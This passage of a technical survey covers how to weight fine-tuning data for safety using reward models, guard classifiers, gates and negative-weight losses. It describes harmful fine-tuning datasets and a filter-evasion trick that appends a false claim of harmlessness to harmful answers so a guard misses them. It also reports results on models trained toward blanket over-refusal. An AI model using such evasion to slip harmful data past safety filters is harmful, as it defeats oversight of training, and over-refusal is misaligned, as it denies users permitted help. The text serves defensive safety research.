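Harmless pairs can still weaken a model's refusals, as those in Alpaca and Dolly did in the experiments described earlier. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models can pick out the data that keeps a model safe. They fine-tuned Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four datasets without harmful content, which covered medicine, Singapore, Python programming and science. They then asked each model 5,000 plain harmful questions and 5,000 reworked by attacks that try to get round refusals.

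In the first test, five reward models each scored the medical dataset, and the team fine-tuned Llama 3 on either the 4,000 highest-scoring pairs or the 4,000 lowest-scoring pairs. For every reward model, fine-tuning on the high-scoring pairs produced a safer model than fine-tuning on the low-scoring ones. However, about half of the selected data differed between reward models, and the safety of the resulting models varied too.

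For the second test, another language model rewrote the answers in the medical, Python and science datasets as structured Markdown with itemised points. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers usually produced a safer model than fine-tuning on the originals, so Li and colleagues reasoned that a reliable reward model should score the rewritten answers higher. Four of the five reward models scored most of the rewritten medical and Python answers lower than the originals, and URM did so for 92% of the Python answers. The fifth, InternLM2, scored 92% of the rewritten medical answers and 97% of the rewritten Python answers higher, although it ranked 34th on RewardBench, a standard test on which the other four ranked in the top 12.

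This shows that a reward score is a poor guide to how fine-tuning will change a model's refusals. Still, "unreliable" is a harsh word for it, because reward models are trained to judge answers, not to predict the effect of training on them. The rewriting also damaged some answers. One instruction asked for a line of Python to square a list of numbers, and the rewritten answer gave squares worked out by hand instead. All five reward models correctly scored it lower. Li and colleagues assume that such failures are rare.

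Two other features of the data affected safety. GPT-4 wrote the Singapore answers, and about 15% of them contained identity text such as "as an AI". The medical instructions told the model to play the role of a medical professional. The table gives the share of unsafe answers from Llama 3 after training on each version of the data.

| Fine-tuning data | Plain questions | Questions with attacks |
|---|---|---|
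| None | 4.4% | 36.7% |
| Medical, original | 15.3% | 95.8% |
| Medical, structured answers | 4.5% | 70.3% |
| Medical, structured answers, no role | 3.0% | 45.7% |
| Singapore, plain paragraphs | 3.1% | 33.5% |
| Singapore, plain paragraphs, no identity text | 39.3% | 90.4% |
| The same, with a tour-guide role added | 64.2% | 96.4% |

Removing the identity text had the largest effect. The sentences around it often apologised and declined part of the request before offering general advice, so the model may have lost examples of polite refusal as well as reminders that it is an AI. That would fit Pham and colleagues' finding that a few refusals protect a model during ordinary fine-tuning.

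The effects depend on the model. Without the identity text, Mistral's rate on plain questions rose from 24.0% to 38.0%, while Qwen2's rose only from 4.3% to 5.8%. Adding the tour-guide role made Mistral slightly safer on plain questions. All the runs used English data and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, so full fine-tuning could give different results.

### Accuracy on safety tests

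Benchmarks for reward models measure how often the right answer gets the highest score. The original *RewardBench* (2024) offers two answers per prompt, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) offers four answers, one of them correct, which lowers that rate to 25%. The leading model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 96.7% on the benchmark's 450 safety prompts but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. General language models acting as judges scored somewhat lower on safety, with Claude Opus 4 at 89.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 88.1%.

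These safety scores overstate how well a reward model will handle a developer's borderline data. Each safety item has one answer that declines and three that comply, and the one that declines is correct. A reward model that always favoured refusals would do very well on this test but would give low scores to sound medical or historical explanations. The original RewardBench also includes prompts that a model should answer.

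High benchmark scores do not guarantee that a reward model will work well in use. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results after reinforcement learning. This supports Li and colleagues' suspicion that developers had overfitted their models to the benchmark. RewardBench 2 tracks later performance better, but Malik and colleagues still warn against simply choosing the top-scoring model. In their reinforcement learning runs, results could drop sharply when the reward model and the model being trained came from different model families.

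Benchmark text is also cleaner than most training data. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reward Auditor* to check how much the gap between a reward model's scores for good and bad answers shrinks after realistic changes, such as typos in the prompt or a different answer format. The model can still rank the answers correctly while its confidence falls, and accuracy alone doesn't measure that drop.

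### Length, confidence and other biases

Reward models learn biases from the choices in their training data. The best known is a preference for long answers, but Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that correcting it can produce the opposite bias. On school mathematics problems, they compared incorrect answers with short and long versions of correct answers. An older reward model favoured the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this preference, penalised length and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

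All five reward models in the study also gave higher scores to answers with a confident tone. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Wrong answers scored higher when stated flatly than when hedged. This could matter for borderline pairs, because careful answers about drug doses or chemical hazards often express uncertainty and may score low because of their tone.

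Correcting the biases one at a time has limits. Fein and colleagues reduced the effects of length and hedging by removing a direction corresponding to each from the reward model's internal activations. The method worked poorly on sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user, and on preferences for the writing style of particular language models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that suppressing one bias can push training toward exploiting another, and cites evidence that a model trained to exploit either length or sycophancy also shows more of the other. Some preference for length is also legitimate, since a longer answer may contain more information.

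A developer can check for these biases before computing any weights by adding a hedge or some padding to a sample of answers and scoring both versions. The difference between the two scores shows how much of the score depends on style.

### Compared with a classifier

A safety classifier checks a single instruction-answer pair against a policy, while a reward model's score can be interpreted reliably only by comparing it with the scores of other answers to the same instruction. The cost model has features of both.

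| | Safety classifier | Helpfulness reward model | Cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Texts with policy labels | Choices of the more helpful answer | Choices of the more harmful answer, plus safety labels |
| Score | Confidence that the text breaks the policy | Rank among answers to one instruction | Degree of harm, with zero as the border |
| To change the standard | Edit the policy, if the classifier accepts one | Collect new choices and retrain | Collect new choices and labels, and retrain |

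A classifier should flag both of two competent phishing emails. A helpfulness reward model ranks the more persuasive one higher, but that ranking doesn't indicate whether either belongs in the training data. If two answers about medication are both harmless, the classifier scores both near zero, while the reward model can still distinguish the clear answer from the muddled one.

Ordering answers by harm is also a different skill from classifying them. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trained one model to do both. Training examples with graded severity accounted for most of the model's gain in ordering, but not in classification. A developer who wants the worst pairs to get the strongest negative weights should therefore test the ordering on pairs whose severity people have judged, even if the classifier's accuracy is high.

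## Turning two scores into one weight

A safety classifier and a preference model each score an answer, but the weighted loss takes one number per pair, so the developer needs a rule for combining the two scores. Most published rules come from reinforcement learning, where the combined number is a reward, and a rule that works for rewards can fail when its output is used as a weight in SFT.

### Sum, product and gate

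Suppose, as an invented example, that helpfulness and safety both run from 0 to 1, with safety equal to one minus the classifier's unsafe score. A weighted sum might count helpfulness at 60% and safety at 40%. A product multiplies the two scores. A gate gives zero weight to any answer with a safety score below 0.8 and weights every other answer by its helpfulness score.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product | Gate |
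|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear soup recipe | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Muddled soup recipe | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Explanation of dangerous drug combinations | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Competent phishing email | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0 |

The sum ranks the phishing email above the muddled recipe because the email's high helpfulness makes up for its near-zero safety. Counting the two scores equally would reverse the order, but the email would still get 0.50. That might do little damage as a reward, since many reinforcement learning methods reinforce an answer only if it scores higher than other answers to the same prompt. In SFT, however, a weight of 0.50 still trains the model to write phishing emails, with half the strength of a weight of 1.

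*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also warns that helpfulness can outweigh safety in a weighted sum. One alternative it lists is to subtract a large penalty when the safety score falls below a threshold. A sum is also sensitive to scale, so a reward model's score of 39 would outweigh any safety score between 0 and 1. The guide therefore suggests normalising the scores before adding them.

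Two experiments give some idea of how much the combining rule matters. *FACES* (2026), a paper on emotional-support conversations, ranked candidate replies under several rules. Critical failures made up 2.4% of the top quarter when the scores were added, but there were none when the scores were combined with a gate or a geometric mean, which is closely related to the product. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) used a summed reward that included a safety bonus and an over-refusal penalty. When the two had similar weights, the model swung between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. The researchers fixed this by making the safety weight much larger, which makes a sum behave almost like a gate.

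*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward OpenAI used to train GPT-5, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both from 0 to 1. A response with a severe violation has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Borderline violations get safety scores between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear refusal that suggests a lawful alternative.

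The team compared this method with training the model either to comply or to refuse, using two models that otherwise shared a training recipe. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the other model. Reviewers found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other's in 30%. The experiment did not compare multiplying the scores with adding or gating them, and the supervised stage changed along with the reward, so the gains cannot be credited to multiplication alone.

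A product has two drawbacks as an SFT weight. It treats the scores symmetrically, so a perfectly helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 gets the same weight as a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.5. It also leaves a small positive weight on harmful answers unless their safety score is exactly zero. A hundred phishing emails weighted at 0.05 each count as much as five at full weight. Yuan and colleagues used a judge model with access to the policy to remove unsafe answers in the supervised stage, and did not apply the product to supplied answers.

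### Gates in practice

Meta used a gate in 2023 to train Llama 2-Chat, which had separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. Both scores ran from 0 to 1. The rule was:

score = safety, if the prompt is tagged as risky or safety is below 0.15; otherwise helpfulness

Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.95. If its safety score is 0.10, its combined score is also 0.10. If its safety score is 0.20, it clears the safety threshold, so its combined score is 0.95. For prompts that Meta had tagged as likely to draw out unsafe answers, the combined score was always the safety score.

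The 0.15 threshold was lenient. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below it were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The other 45% would have passed the gate on an untagged prompt. Meta then converted the scores to a wider scale, standardised them and used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A safety score of 0.10 is therefore a low reward, but as an SFT weight it would still train the model slightly towards the unsafe answer. A developer who borrows this rule should replace low safety scores with zero or a negative number.

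*SafeSearch* (2025), a method for training search agents, gives an unsafe answer a fixed negative score. Only safe answers receive their helpfulness score.

Qwen Team tested what happens if the reward ignores helpfulness. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one of two rewards. The first gave 1 to any output that Qwen3Guard judged safe and 0 to the rest. The second used a helpfulness score, but capped it at −10 for unsafe outputs and at −5 for refusals. These are the results without step-by-step reasoning, on a test set made up mostly of harmful prompts:

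| Reward | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (larger Qwen3 model) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Capped helpfulness | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

Safety alone taught the model to refuse almost everything. The second reward avoided this, though how safe the result looks depends on the judge.

The cap on refusals should not carry over to SFT weights. In reinforcement learning, the model can try other answers and find one that is safe without being a refusal, but a fixed dataset may contain only the refusal. Pham and colleagues also found that refusals of harmful requests protected a model's safety better than other kinds of pair.

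### A rule worked on five pairs

A gate can also have more than two outcomes. In the next example, u is the classifier's unsafe score for the answer, and r is the answer's preference score minus the average score of other answers to the same prompt. σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, so σ(r) is 0.5 for an average answer, where r = 0.

| Unsafe score u | Weight |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | σ(r) |
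| From 0.2 to below 0.6 | 0.4 × σ(r) |
| From 0.6 to below 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 or above | −0.2 |

The thresholds, the multipliers and the scores below are all invented for illustration.

| Pair | u | r | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good harmless answer | 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Poor harmless answer | 0.02 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| Borderline explanation | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| Refusal of a harmful request | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
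| Compliance with the same request | 0.96 | 0.4 | −0.20 |

The borderline explanation, which is useful but somewhat risky, gets σ(0.9) × 0.4 ≈ 0.71 × 0.4 ≈ 0.28. The compliant answer has a preference score above the average for its prompt, so a weighted sum would have raised its weight. The gate leaves that score out and gives the answer a small negative weight.

Classifier errors can do the most damage at the highest scores. If the guard gave a refusal a score of 0.95 because the request was dangerous, the refusal would get a weight of −0.2, and the model would learn to refuse less. A developer can use the refusal labels from WildGuard or Qwen3Guard to exempt refusals from negative weights.

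The thresholds only make sense for one version of one classifier, so the developer needs to check them again whenever the classifier or its calibration changes. Suppose the developer recalibrates the scores by dividing the logits by 2, as in the earlier example of temperature scaling. The compliant answer's score falls from 0.96 to 0.83, and its weight changes from −0.2 to 0. The other four pairs stay in their bands.

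If an overconfident classifier scores nearly every answer close to 0 or 1, the two middle bands will be almost empty, and the rule will reduce to learning an answer or pushing away from it. A classifier with an explicit middle label, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", may fill those bands more reliably than a threshold on confidence.

### The effective number of pairs

Unequal weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

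n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals the number of pairs when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when one pair dominates. The calculation covers only the positive weights because a negative weight would cancel part of the sum. The four positive weights sum to 2.01 and their squares to 1.18, so n_eff is 2.01² / 1.18 ≈ 3.4, which means the four pairs count for about as much as 3.4 equally weighted ones.

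Moving a threshold changes n_eff. If the zero band starts at 0.4 instead of 0.6, the borderline explanation gets zero weight, and n_eff falls to 2.7. If full weight extends up to 0.5 instead of 0.2, the explanation gets a weight of 0.71, and n_eff rises to 3.7.

With five pairs the loss is easy to see in the table, but in a large dataset it can go unnoticed. If 1,000 pairs have a weight of 1 and 99,000 have a weight of 0.01, the effective number is only about 3,900. A very small effective number is a sign that a few pairs will dominate training. A large one doesn't prove the weights are good, since giving every pair a weight of 1, including the phishing emails, would maximise it.

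### Normalising the weights

In plain gradient descent, each update equals the learning rate times the weight times the gradient, so a fixed weight of 0.4 has the same effect as cutting the learning rate to 40% of its value for that pair. The four positive weights in the example average 0.50, so training with them takes steps about half as large as ordinary SFT on the same pairs. If the weighted model is safer, the smaller steps may be part of the reason.

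A developer can remove this difference by dividing every weight by the average positive weight. The five weights become 1.53, 0.62, 0.57, 1.29 and −0.40. Their ratios stay the same, but the negative weight doubles from −0.2 to −0.40, which matters if the developer chose −0.2 for a particular learning rate. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying all the weights by the same number makes little difference to it. The differences in weight between pairs still affect training.

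Another option is to normalise the weights within each batch, the small group of pairs that the model processes before each update. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which trains a guard model, divides its weighted loss by the sum of the weights. *Antibody* (2026), a defence against harmful fine-tuning data, uses a softmax, which makes the weights in a batch positive and ensures they add up to 1.

Normalising weights within each batch keeps the step size steady, but a pair's influence then depends on which other pairs are in its batch. Two borderline explanations with weights of 0.28 would each get 0.5 in a batch of their own, the same as two excellent answers, so their lower weights would have no effect.

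When some weights are negative, dividing by the sum of all the weights can inflate them or reverse their signs. In a batch with the weights 0.31 and −0.20, the sum is 0.11, and dividing by it gives 2.8 and −1.8. Adding a second harmful pair with a weight of −0.20 makes the sum −0.09. Dividing by that reverses every sign, so the model would learn the harmful answers and avoid the harmless one. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values prevents both problems.

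Answer length also affects how much a pair counts. If the loss on a pair is the sum over its tokens, a 20-token refusal with a weight of 0.65 has a total weight of 13, and a 400-token borderline explanation with a weight of 0.28 has a total of 112. Averaging each answer's loss over its own tokens before applying the weight makes each pair count in proportion to its weight.

### Scoring parts of an answer

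A single weight treats an answer as equally safe from beginning to end, but some answers refuse in the first sentence and comply in the second. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, showed that a single verdict can fail badly on such answers. They used a guard model to remove the pairs it flagged from PureBad, an entirely harmful dataset from Qi and colleagues' experiments, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on the rest. They then had GPT-4o judge how many of the model's answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, were safe.

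The original model gave safe answers 90.2% of the time. Fine-tuning on the unfiltered data cut this to 3.3%, while fine-tuning on data filtered with IBM's Granite Guardian, which missed 3% of the harmful pairs, cut it only to 79.2%. The team then added two sentences to the end of every harmful answer, claiming that it contained nothing harmful, and left the harmful instructions in place. With this ending, Granite Guardian missed 34% of the harmful answers, and the model trained on the filtered data gave safe answers only 14.8% of the time.

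To fix this, the team runs the guard on partial answers. Their STAR score (Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response), written S, is the guard's probability that the answer so far is safe, or one minus the partial answer's unsafe score. The developer computes it after every few tokens. One example answer contains a refusal to attack a database, then a script, then another refusal. Its score rises during the first refusal, falls sharply when the script begins, and recovers at the end. The average score of the harmful answers with the misleading ending stays near zero until the last few sentences.

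Their training method, dynamic safety shaping, uses the score to set the loss on each token:

loss = S × (−log π(token)) + (1 − S) × λ × KL

π(token) is the probability the model gives the token in the training answer. KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The constant λ sets the strength of this second term, and the team used 0.5.

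If S is 0.95, the ordinary loss has weight 0.95 and the KL term has weight 0.025, so training is close to normal SFT. If S is 0.05, the weights are 0.05 and 0.475, and training mostly keeps the model near its starting point. No token has a negative weight. The model learns very little from harmful text, and the KL term counteracts what it does learn.

Staying close to the reference model is only as safe as that model. Given a harmful request and the start of a compliant answer, the original Llama 3.2 1B continued safely only 13.3% of the time. A model trained with the new loss on a mix of maths, harmful and safe data did so 44.4% of the time.

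Peng and colleagues also prove that the trained model's rate of harmful answers cannot exceed the reference model's by more than √(2ε) plus the guard's worst miss rate, where ε is the average KL divergence over a whole answer. This guarantee is weak because √(2ε) reaches 1, the highest possible rate, when ε is 0.5. The derivation of the square-root term doesn't use the guard, so the term would apply to any training method that kept the model equally close to its starting point.

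### Results against plain filtering

The experiments are more informative. The table gives the share of AdvBench answers judged safe after fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B, with Granite Guardian as the guard.

| Training data | No filtering | Filtering | Dynamic safety shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 3.3% | 79.2% | 89.4% |
| All harmful, plus trusted safe pairs | 68.7% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Maths with 5% harmful pairs | 4.2% | 55.2% | 95.0% |
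| Maths, harmful and safe pairs (9:1:1) | 89.5% | 94.2% | 97.5% |

In the first setting, the paper reports an average relative improvement of 20.41% over filtering across two tests. Safety rose by 10.2 percentage points on AdvBench and by 15.8 on HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues' test set.

The advantage is much smaller when the data includes safe pairs, which in these experiments are harmful requests paired with refusals. A developer who curates a general instruction dataset will usually have many refusals, so the rows with safe pairs better indicate what the developer could gain. Maths accuracy was about the same for both methods in the mixed setting, at 35.6% with filtering and 35.1% with the new loss.

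On answers with the misleading ending, the method was far better than filtering, with 84.6% safe against 14.8%. It also worked on five other models with up to 8 billion parameters. But it differs from filtering in two ways. It scores partial answers, and it uses a KL term to pull the model back towards the reference. Finer scoring alone seems to have a modest effect. On the misleading answers, scoring after every token gave 86.9% safe, and scoring after every 15 tokens gave 81.5%. Much of the gain may therefore come from the KL term, which a developer could also apply to whole pairs.

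The choice of guard mattered less with the new loss than with filtering. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 18% of the harmful pairs, and filtering with it left the model only 56.4% safe. With the new loss and the same guard, the model was 90.2% safe, the best result of the four guards tested. Peng and colleagues write that safety tracks the guard's miss rate, but their AdvBench figures don't show that pattern.

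Scoring partial answers takes extra computation. With the smaller Granite Guardian on eight A40 GPUs, scoring 100 harmful answers took 1.9 minutes when done after every token and 0.43 minutes when done after every five. Scoring a million similar answers after every five tokens would take about three days. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard could need less computation because it doesn't reprocess the earlier text for each new token. In about 86% of the 813 answers in Qwen Team's test, its first warning fell in the sentence that people had marked as the start of the problem.

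A later comparison was less favourable to dynamic safety shaping. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, tested it against other defences on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, mixing harmful pairs into ordinary tasks. Their own method, which adjusts the model's attention instead of weighting the data, produced fewer harmful answers than dynamic safety shaping, by 8.44% on average, and fewer than an older method called Lisa, by 5.46%. Lisa therefore did better than dynamic safety shaping here, whereas Peng and colleagues had found it slightly less safe. Each team tested its own method against its rivals', and the ranking evidently depends on the models and data.

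### Other ways to weight tokens

Token weights can also come from language models other than guards. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model, one on harmful pairs and one on good examples of the intended task. It scores each token by its log probability under the harmful copy minus its log probability under the task copy. A token with a probability of 0.5 under the harmful copy and 0.05 under the task copy scores log 10 ≈ 2.3, which suggests that it belongs to harmful text. The method gives the highest-scoring tokens a weight of zero and keeps the rest of the answer.

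The team first tried a simpler method, giving the first five tokens of every answer a weight of zero. They chose the opening tokens because fine-tuning changes a model's safety most there, where a refusal and a compliant reply diverge. The model became safer but less useful, because the opening words also carry information about the task. Some later tokens had also moved towards the harmful copy, and a fixed cut-off would miss them.

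*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) keeps the safety-relevant tokens but limits how much training can change the model's predictions for them. It finds these tokens by comparing the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its base version assign to each token. When up to 10% of the training data was harmful, the fine-tuned models complied with 5.75% to 9.27% of the harmful requests in one test and 13.5% to 29.5% in another. Their accuracy on the intended tasks stayed close to that of models fine-tuned the ordinary way.

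## What a negative weight does during training

In the five-pair example, the answer that complied with a harmful request got a weight of −0.2. A weight of zero would have kept the model from learning that answer, but would not have made the answer less likely. If pretraining has made a phishing email a likely reply to a phishing request, that reply remains likely after the pair is deleted. A negative weight lowers its probability directly, using text the developer already has.

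However, using a negative weight unchanged in the weighted loss can wreck the model. Researchers have proposed several fixes, but they tested most of them on mathematics or on unlearning (making a model forget chosen text), and only a few on harmful instruction data.

### Why the push never stops

A pair with weight w adds −w log p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gives its answer. With w = −0.2, this term is 0.2 log p, which equals −0.46 at p = 0.1 and falls by another 0.46 with each further tenfold drop in p. The loss therefore has no lowest value, even when good pairs are added. *RIFT* proves this by sending the probability of a single bad answer to zero while keeping every other answer's probability above a fixed level, and showing that the total loss still falls without limit.

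The slope of this term with respect to p is 0.2/p, which is 2 at p = 0.1 and 200 at p = 0.001. *RIFT* describes this as a gradient explosion, since the slope gets steeper the better the model suppresses the answer. But training changes p only indirectly, through the logits. For a one-token answer, a small rise in the token's logit raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the slope with respect to the logit is:

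(0.2 / p) × p(1 − p) = 0.2(1 − p)

The push on the logit is 0.18 at p = 0.1 and 0.1998 at p = 0.001, and it stays close to 0.2 however improbable the token becomes. With a positive weight, the pull is also proportional to 1 − p, but p rises during training, so the pull shrinks toward zero as the model learns the answer.

Pushing a response's probability down without limit damages the model's other answers, because the same parameters produce them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on these solutions with a reward of +1 for correct ones and −1 for wrong ones. About a third of the solutions were wrong. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's solutions didn't state a final answer in the required form.

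Stopping training early or penalizing movement away from the original model can prevent the collapse. The paper argues that these measures work by reducing or removing the influence of the negative examples, which also limits what the model can learn from them.

### Loss terms with a floor

*RIFT* keeps the usual logarithm for pairs with positive weights and replaces it with the probability itself for pairs with negative weights:

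L = −Σ₊ w log p − Σ₋ w p

For w = −0.2, the negative pair's term is 0.2p, where p is the answer's probability, so the term lies between 0 and 0.2. Once p is near zero, lowering it further has almost no effect on the term.

*A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) traces unlikelihood training to work on repetitive text. The method uses −log(1 − p) for each token of the bad answer, which also reaches its minimum of zero when p is zero. The table compares how hard each loss pushes down a bad token's logit, with a strength of 0.2 throughout.

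| Token's probability | Plain negative weight: 0.2(1 − p) | Unlikelihood: 0.2p | Linear term: 0.2p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

Both repairs, the linear term and unlikelihood, push less on a token as it becomes improbable, and they differ most on tokens the model strongly expects. At a probability of 0.9, the linear term pushes on the logit only a tenth as hard as unlikelihood does, although *RIFT* defends it as a strong correction where the model is confidently wrong. The linear term will therefore be slow to change a harmful answer that the model is already very likely to give. *RIFT* rejected unlikelihood, −log(1 − p), because it grows without limit as p approaches 1, which often made training diverge.

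When a good and a bad answer to the same instruction begin with the same word, unlikelihood keeps the model from giving that word as high a probability as it should. If the good answer has a weight of 1 and the unlikelihood term a strength of β, the combined loss on the shared word is −log p − β log(1 − p), where p is the word's probability. This loss is lowest at p = 1 / (1 + β), which is 0.83 for β = 0.2 and 0.5 for β = 1. With the linear term, the combined loss keeps falling all the way to p = 1, provided β is at most 1. Tuan and Wang cite unlikelihood's strong negative gradients on shared tokens as one reason it easily damages a model's language.

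### The problem of long answers

In *RIFT*'s formula, p is the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has 400 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the answer's probability is 0.9⁴⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. The linear term's gradient is proportional to p, so it would be practically zero from the first step, and the pair would have the same effect as one with weight zero.

The solutions in *RIFT*'s experiments could be up to 4,096 tokens long. Its appendix explains the linear term using the probabilities of individual tokens, so its code may apply the term to each token separately, although the formula doesn't. A developer who copied the formula literally would in effect remove the long harmful answers from training.

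Tuan and Wang analyse a loss called ExMATE that avoids this problem. It averages the log probabilities of the answer's T tokens before converting the result back to a probability:

exp((1/T) Σ log p_t)

For the 400-token answer this gives 0.9, as it would for an answer of any length with the same token probabilities.

### Pushes that fade as the answer recedes

Other repairs compare the answer's probability with what it was at the start. Let ρ be the probability the model now gives to the answer, divided by the probability the reference model gives it. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a method designed for unlearning, uses this loss for each bad answer:

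(2/β) log(1 + ρ^β)

The NPO loss can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound with preventing the collapse. The loss's gradient is the plain negative push multiplied by 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, at a rate set by the constant β. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out that NPO turns into the plain push as β approaches zero.

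*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* introduces TOPR, a method that leaves the updates from good answers unchanged and multiplies the updates from bad ones by ρ, capped at 1. ρ is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer, divided by the probability that the model that wrote it gave it. The paper proves that this objective is bounded if the factor can shrink to zero. Any minimum above zero makes the objective unbounded again.

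| ρ | NPO factor, β = 0.1 | NPO factor, β = 1 | TOPR factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With NPO, ρ starts at 1 whatever the answer's length, so NPO does push on long answers. But ρ multiplies the changes in probability across all tokens, so small changes add up over a long answer. If every token's probability falls by just 1%, ρ is 0.82 for a 20-token answer and 0.018 for a 400-token one. With β = 1, NPO keeps 90% of its push on the short answer but less than 4% on the long one, even though the token probabilities have barely changed. A smaller β delays this fading, and at β = 0.1 NPO would still have 80% of its push on the long answer.

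TOPR is less suited to instruction data than to mathematics. In its experiments, the model wrote its own wrong solutions, so ρ started at 1. In a supplied dataset, a person or another model wrote the harmful answer. The developer may not know the writer's probability for that answer, and the model in training may assign it such a low probability that the push is negligible from the start. Using the reference model's probability in place of the writer's would avoid this and make TOPR behave much like NPO.

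### Negative weights against removal in mathematics

*RIFT* tested its linear term on models that wrote eight solutions to each of 3,000 problems from the MATH dataset. Correct solutions had a weight of +1.0 and wrong ones −0.2. The comparison method trained only on the correct solutions. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of maths problems.

| Model | Before training | Wrong solutions removed | Wrong solutions at −0.2 |
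|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.5% | 25.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.0% | 45.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 42.4% | 44.3% |

The negative weights did better in every comparison, including when the problems came from a different dataset, NuminaMath. But the removal runs used a learning rate five times as high as the *RIFT* runs, so some of the difference may be due to the learning rate rather than the wrong solutions.

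In the sensitivity test, the smallest model's average accuracy was 37.5%, 36.8% and 37.2% with weights of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8, and each figure varied by one to two points between runs. *RIFT* takes this as a sign that the method is robust, but the results would also be similar if the negative term had very little effect, as the whole-answer formula predicts. A run with a weight of zero at the same learning rate would distinguish the two explanations, but the test didn't include one.

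*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* provides better evidence because it trained the same model with the same method both on all the solutions and on only the correct ones. Training on only the correct solutions was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy on GSM8K. The negative examples mainly helped with problems the model had rarely or never solved.

In the paper's experiments, TOPR also worked best when correct solutions made up an effective 10–20% of the data. That figure should not guide safety weighting, because a safety classifier makes many mistakes, whereas a script can check maths answers almost perfectly. Harmful pairs are also usually a small minority of an instruction dataset.

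In *Elite-Weighted Supervised Fine-Tuning for Goal-Directed Molecular Optimization*, Wa, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained molecule-design models on the highest-scoring molecules found so far. Most of the benefit came from choosing which molecules to train on, and giving the chosen ones different weights was unnecessary. They also warn that mixing positive and negative weights can leave the loss without a lower bound. Their setting differs from training on a fixed instruction dataset because a molecule generator can keep proposing better candidates.

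### Training on unsafe answers

*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, by Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), reports the most direct safety test of negative learning in SFT. They trained each of four pretrained models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on 20,000 everyday pairs from Alpaca plus at most 1,000 harmful pairs. To collect the harmful answers, they fine-tuned each model on ordinary instructions, asked it toxic questions, and kept the replies that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged.

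They used two methods to make these answers less likely. One was an unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), where the paper defines p as the probability of the whole answer. The loss had a large effect, so the code presumably averages over tokens or computes the loss for each token separately.

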